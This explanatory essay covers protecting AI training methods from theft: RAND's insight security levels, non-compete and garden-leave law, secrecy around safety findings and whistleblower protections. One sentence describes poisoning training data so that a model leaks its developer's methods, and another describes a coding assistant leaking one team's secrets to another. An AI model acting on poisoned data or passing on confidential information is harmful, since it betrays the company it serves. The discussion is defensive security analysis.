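months of progress = 12 × ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*r*)

| Saving from the method | Field improves 3× a year | 6× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the computing power | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.1 months |
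| Nine-tenths of the computing power | 25 months | 15 months | 7 months |

A competitor might find the same method sooner than that. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models scored within about 0.2 points of each other while the best score rose by 0.55 points a year, so the leading developers were probably only a few months apart. This suggests that none of them keeps a decisive method to itself for long, though it does not show whether the others invent it, read about it or hire someone who knows it.

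Training methods may now be losing their value faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an outside assessment that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago. If its competitors have sped up as much, a given method now keeps its owner ahead for about half as long.

But some methods last. Developers still build on the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017. A stolen method also keeps saving money for the company that obtained it until something better replaces it, even after the original owner has lost its lead. The saving matters most to a developer that can't get enough chips. A company choosing what to protect has to guess which methods will last, often before it has finished testing them.

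### Forty-four ways for a method to leak

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a RAND study on protecting training methods. Twenty experts contributed, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time. The experts rated how feasible each route of attack was for each class of attacker, and how well various defences would stop it. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or too strong, and adjusted their proposed levels accordingly.

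Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as a specialty. Four worked in security engineering, four in security leadership and three on attacks that use human sources, with some overlap. The group therefore knew much more about stopping leaks than about how the defences would affect researchers' daily work.

The study lists 44 routes of attack, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier study of weights and six are new. Three of the new ones are surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. A fourth is elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards a secret without the researcher noticing, for example over dinner at a conference. In the fifth, an attacker tampers with training data so that a model later gives away its developer's methods.

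The sixth is the risk from former employees. The experts thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit it, since they only need to find a former employee who is willing to talk. Some former employees might not realise that what they know is secret. RAND's example seems to be Linwei Ding, but he copied Google's files while he still worked there. Liang Mong-song's move from TSMC to Samsung is a better example of someone leaving with knowledge in his head.

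An AI coding assistant can also leak methods inside the company. If it can read all of the company's code, it might answer one team's question with another team's secret. Developers that rely heavily on such assistants need to give each one the same access limits as the person using it.

### Dividing a recipe between teams

RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person can reach only the part their work needs. Its five insight security levels (ISLs) apply this increasingly strictly. Each builds on the matching weight security level (WSL), but a company can aim for different levels for the two, such as WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods.

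| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | How the company divides information | Other measures that affect staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | It doesn't | Monitoring of important computers |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Security training, exit procedures, no secrets over insecure channels |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Compartments with codewords, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements; software enforces the boundaries and logs transfers | Behaviour monitoring, clean desks, limits on screenshots, no personal devices or USB drives |
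| ISL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in standard operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people must approve access to the most sensitive methods | Travel limits, reporting of relationships, searches on leaving secure areas, remote work only from approved places |
| ISL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Separate buildings; nobody works in two of the top compartments | Government-style clearance, no remote work on methods, possibly housing on site |

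Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company that has found a cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the savings depend on the data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

At ISL2 she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader for a summary of the part that matters to her. At ISL3 an authorised researcher writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. At ISL4 two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security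 officer reviews it, and someone hands it over on a storage device at an agreed place.

ISL2 already provides much of the benefit in this example. Dr Chen gets an answer without seeing the recipe, and it takes two conversations. But ISL2 depends on managers' judgement, and a manager with a deadline may find it easier to share the whole document.

Compartments offer less protection against losing the people who developed the recipe, because they know all of it and are the people a competitor would most like to hire. A competitor could also hire one person from each compartment and combine what they know, but it would have to recruit more people, and the former employer would be more likely to notice.

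One ISL4 measure could harm the company's own research. To trace leaks, RAND suggests giving people slightly different versions of a document, such as a training recipe with altered settings. If an alteration hurt performance, a team might spend weeks working out why its results were worse than everyone else's.

### Contracts, exit interviews and retention pay

Most technology companies already ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, but a promise to protect "all confidential information" does little to help a researcher decide what they can say at a new job. RAND's agreements for each compartment are more useful because they identify which project is secret. An agreement can also be too broad to enforce. In 2020 a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a securities trader out of his field.

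An exit interview lets the company explain which specific methods remain secret, collect devices and ask where the employee is going. RAND also recommends promptly cutting off all access and getting confirmation that nothing remains in personal accounts. A prompt cutoff would have helped Apple, which says its former engineer Chang Liu could still open its network storage after joining OpenAI. An employee can lie about a new job, as TSMC believes Lo Wei-jen did, but the lie may be useful evidence later.

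These steps are cheap and mainly help honest people avoid mistakes, but they can't make anyone forget what they know. A researcher who sees a new colleague about to repeat a failed experiment will find it hard to keep quiet, and even their reaction might reveal the result.

Retention pay works earlier, by giving people a reason to stay. A company might award shares that an employee receives over four years, so that leaving after two means giving up half. This is legal almost everywhere and doesn't restrict where people work next. But a competitor can pay a new hire for the shares they gave up. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Retention pay also doesn't stop an employee who wants to leave for reasons other than money, or one who stays and leaks.

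### Paid leave and bans on joining a competitor

Garden leave, like a non-compete clause, keeps an employee away from competitors, but the employee stays on the payroll during a notice period and does no work. According to the law firm CMS, companies use both mainly for senior executives and people with access to confidential information or important business relationships.

British courts enforce a non-compete clause only if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Google DeepMind has used such clauses for some of its UK staff. DIGITIMES Asia reported that they last up to six months, or a year for senior researchers, on full salary. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that they apply especially to people on key projects such as the Gemini models, and that Google defended them as standard.

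Delay may protect training methods better than it protects most secrets. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by 59% in six months and by 83% in a year. By the end of a year's leave, competitors would have matched much of what a researcher knew. That pace also makes leave hard on researchers, because their skills go out of date. Leave does little to protect an idea that stays useful for years, and it doesn't stop a researcher from talking to friends.

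The British government proposed in 2023 to limit non-compete clauses to three months, but it left office the next year without enacting the limit. Coleman and Pollard pointed out in *UK Government Provides Details on Non-Compete Three-Month Limit* that the proposal would not have applied to garden leave. The law firm Slaughter and May advised employers to check that their contracts had long enough notice periods and that shares would stop vesting once someone gave notice. A company like DeepMind could therefore have used garden leave to keep people away from competitors for almost as long as it could without the limit.

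Google could not impose the same terms on its researchers in California. A state law from 1872 voids contracts that stop someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions. Since January 2024, the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states. The reasoning is that workers should be free to change jobs and employers free to hire them, and that a company can still sue anyone who takes its secrets.

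California makes an exception for people who sell a business. Founders who sell an AI start-up can promise not to compete with the buyer, but their ordinary employees cannot.

California's rejection of inevitable disclosure dates from 2002, when the lock maker Schlage tried to stop a sales executive from working for its competitor Kwikset. The doctrine can bar people from a job even if they have taken nothing. An appeals court objected that this gives the employer an after-the-fact non-compete clause that the employee never agreed to or got paid for. Taiwan's courts, by contrast, barred Liang from working for Samsung after his non-compete had expired.

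The inevitable disclosure argument holds that a former employee could not do a new job without using the old employer's trade secrets. It fits AI researchers well, because someone who has spent years training language models could hardly do the same work elsewhere without drawing on what they learned. A court that accepted the argument for one researcher would have trouble rejecting it for most others, and few of them could then change jobs.

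### When the protection costs more than the leak

At ISL5, researchers who need to combine ideas from several areas may not be able to do so. Long before that, a compartment can hide a failed experiment from another team, which then repeats it. A developer can weigh such delays against the lead it might lose to a leak. Let *d* be the share by which protection slows research, *q* the reduction in the yearly chance of a leak, and *m* the months of lead that a leak would cost. On these terms, protection is worthwhile when

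*q* × *m* > 12 × *d*

Suppose a leak would shorten a lab's lead by five months, and compartments cut the chance of one from 20% to 10% a year. Compartments would then save half a month of lead a year on average. They would be worth having if they slowed research by 1%, which would lose 0.12 months a year, but not if they slowed it by 10%, which would lose 1.2 months.

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The formula also includes only commercial harm. A method that helped someone make a weapon could justify a much longer delay.

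RAND's experts disagreed about much the same trade-off, namely whether a given company's methods were worth the disruption. They largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments and the danger from insiders, and mostly agreed that strict security works better but costs a lot. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted some physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against a hostile state. Each group may be generalising from the attackers it knows best.

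The researchers leave the argument open, saying each company has to judge what its methods are worth. They think a company could reach ISL3 without becoming unrecognisable, since defence contractors already work under similar rules. Preparing for ISL4 and ISL5 could take years and might require a government's help. ISL2 and selected parts of ISL3 seem a sensible limit for most methods that competitors will match within months.

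### Safety findings that stay inside

Secrecy can keep safety information from people who could use it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers.

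That worry is reasonable, because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research could serve as instructions for another. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. This is a fair compromise for a report, though it doesn't let another developer's safety team learn from the evidence.

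Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to agree on limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures showing how well the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onward, predict text after the first stage of training. He suggested that companies use this measure to set common limits, and pause at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, and noted that labs rarely share such data. Competitors can learn something about a company's progress from these figures, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to publish first.

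A company can't always publish its safety methods and keep the rest secret, because some safety methods are also commercially valuable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly out of research on getting AI systems to do what people want, but it also made language models much more useful and easier to sell. If its inventors had kept it secret, they might have gained a large commercial lead, and everyone else's models would have been harder to control.

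### The case for letting people leave

The best-known argument for job mobility compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. Both were centres of the electronics industry in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley was well ahead by the end of the 1980s. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian attributed its lead to engineers who changed jobs often and exchanged ideas with friends at other companies. Boston's large computer makers did more of their work in-house and expected people to stay. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that the law was an important cause, because Massachusetts enforced non-compete clauses and California did not.

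Critics think this overstates the law's effect. Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman point out that Boston's companies specialised in minicomputers, which lost their market to personal computers and workstations. They also argue that California companies could discourage departures in other ways, including deferred pay and trade secret suits. Comparing two regions can't separate these explanations.

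Later research supports part of the argument. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in technology centres in other states. Rates were similarly high elsewhere in California, which suggests a statewide cause. They found no such difference in other industries. Michigan offers a cleaner test because it started to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that its inventors then changed jobs less, especially those with narrow specialties, as many AI researchers have.

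More movement of researchers between companies doesn't prove more innovation, and the company that loses a researcher may lose more than the new employer gains. But Contigiani and colleagues found that the inevitable disclosure doctrine reduced inventors' output, which suggests that restrictions can do real harm. AI companies have also gained from mobility. By 2023 all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google, and several of them had founded AI companies. A developer that wants to stop its own researchers from leaving usually still wants to hire researchers from other companies.

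### Researchers from abroad

The strictest measures would exclude many of the people who do the research. At ISL5, RAND suggests limiting some methods to staff with clearance from a single country, such as cleared "U.S. persons", and not routinely sharing them with foreign nationals. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than had taken them in the United States. A company that excluded foreign nationals would lose some of its best researchers or have to keep them away from its most important work.

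Some of the milder measures would also affect foreign-born staff more. Travel limits at ISL4 are a minor nuisance for someone whose family lives in Ohio, but could stop someone from visiting a sick parent in Beijing. Staff with relatives abroad would also have more relationships to report, and the mistaken prosecutions of scientists with ties to China give them good reason to worry about how the company would interpret those relationships.

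Federal law generally forbids US employers to turn away permanent residents because they are not citizens, so a company can't adopt a citizens-only rule unless a law or government contract requires one. Federal law also forbids discrimination by national origin. A company can avoid much of the unfairness by judging people on their access and conduct, and applying the same checks to everyone in a compartment.

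### Employees who want to report a danger

Confidentiality terms can also stop employees from warning the public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried the signatories.

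The immunity in federal trade secret law has this limit too, because it covers reports only if they are made in confidence to an official or a lawyer and concern a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosing the secret in a court filing under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation can show the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

This protection is valuable, but it would not cover an employee who gave a training method to a journalist, an outside researcher or a colleague at another company. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence. The employee may still have to fight a lawsuit before benefiting from the immunity. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the case early because Loftus had not yet shown that he met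 the conditions for immunity.

OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how unclear the boundaries can be. He says he had warned board members that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its methods, and that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was that he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that his security warnings led to his dismissal. The immunity would not have covered sharing the document, because the three researchers were neither officials nor his lawyers.

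California's SB 53 fills part of the gap by also protecting employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It does not protect employees who publish the secret.

Strict security could undermine these protections without changing anyone's legal rights. An employee who sees only one compartment may not know enough to recognise a danger. RAND's insider-risk monitoring at ISL4 covers the content of staff communications and records of who contacted whom, so it could reveal that someone had written to a regulator. A company could reduce both risks by exempting messages to regulators and lawyers from monitoring, and by letting staff take concerns to someone who can see every compartment but does not report to the managers who run them.
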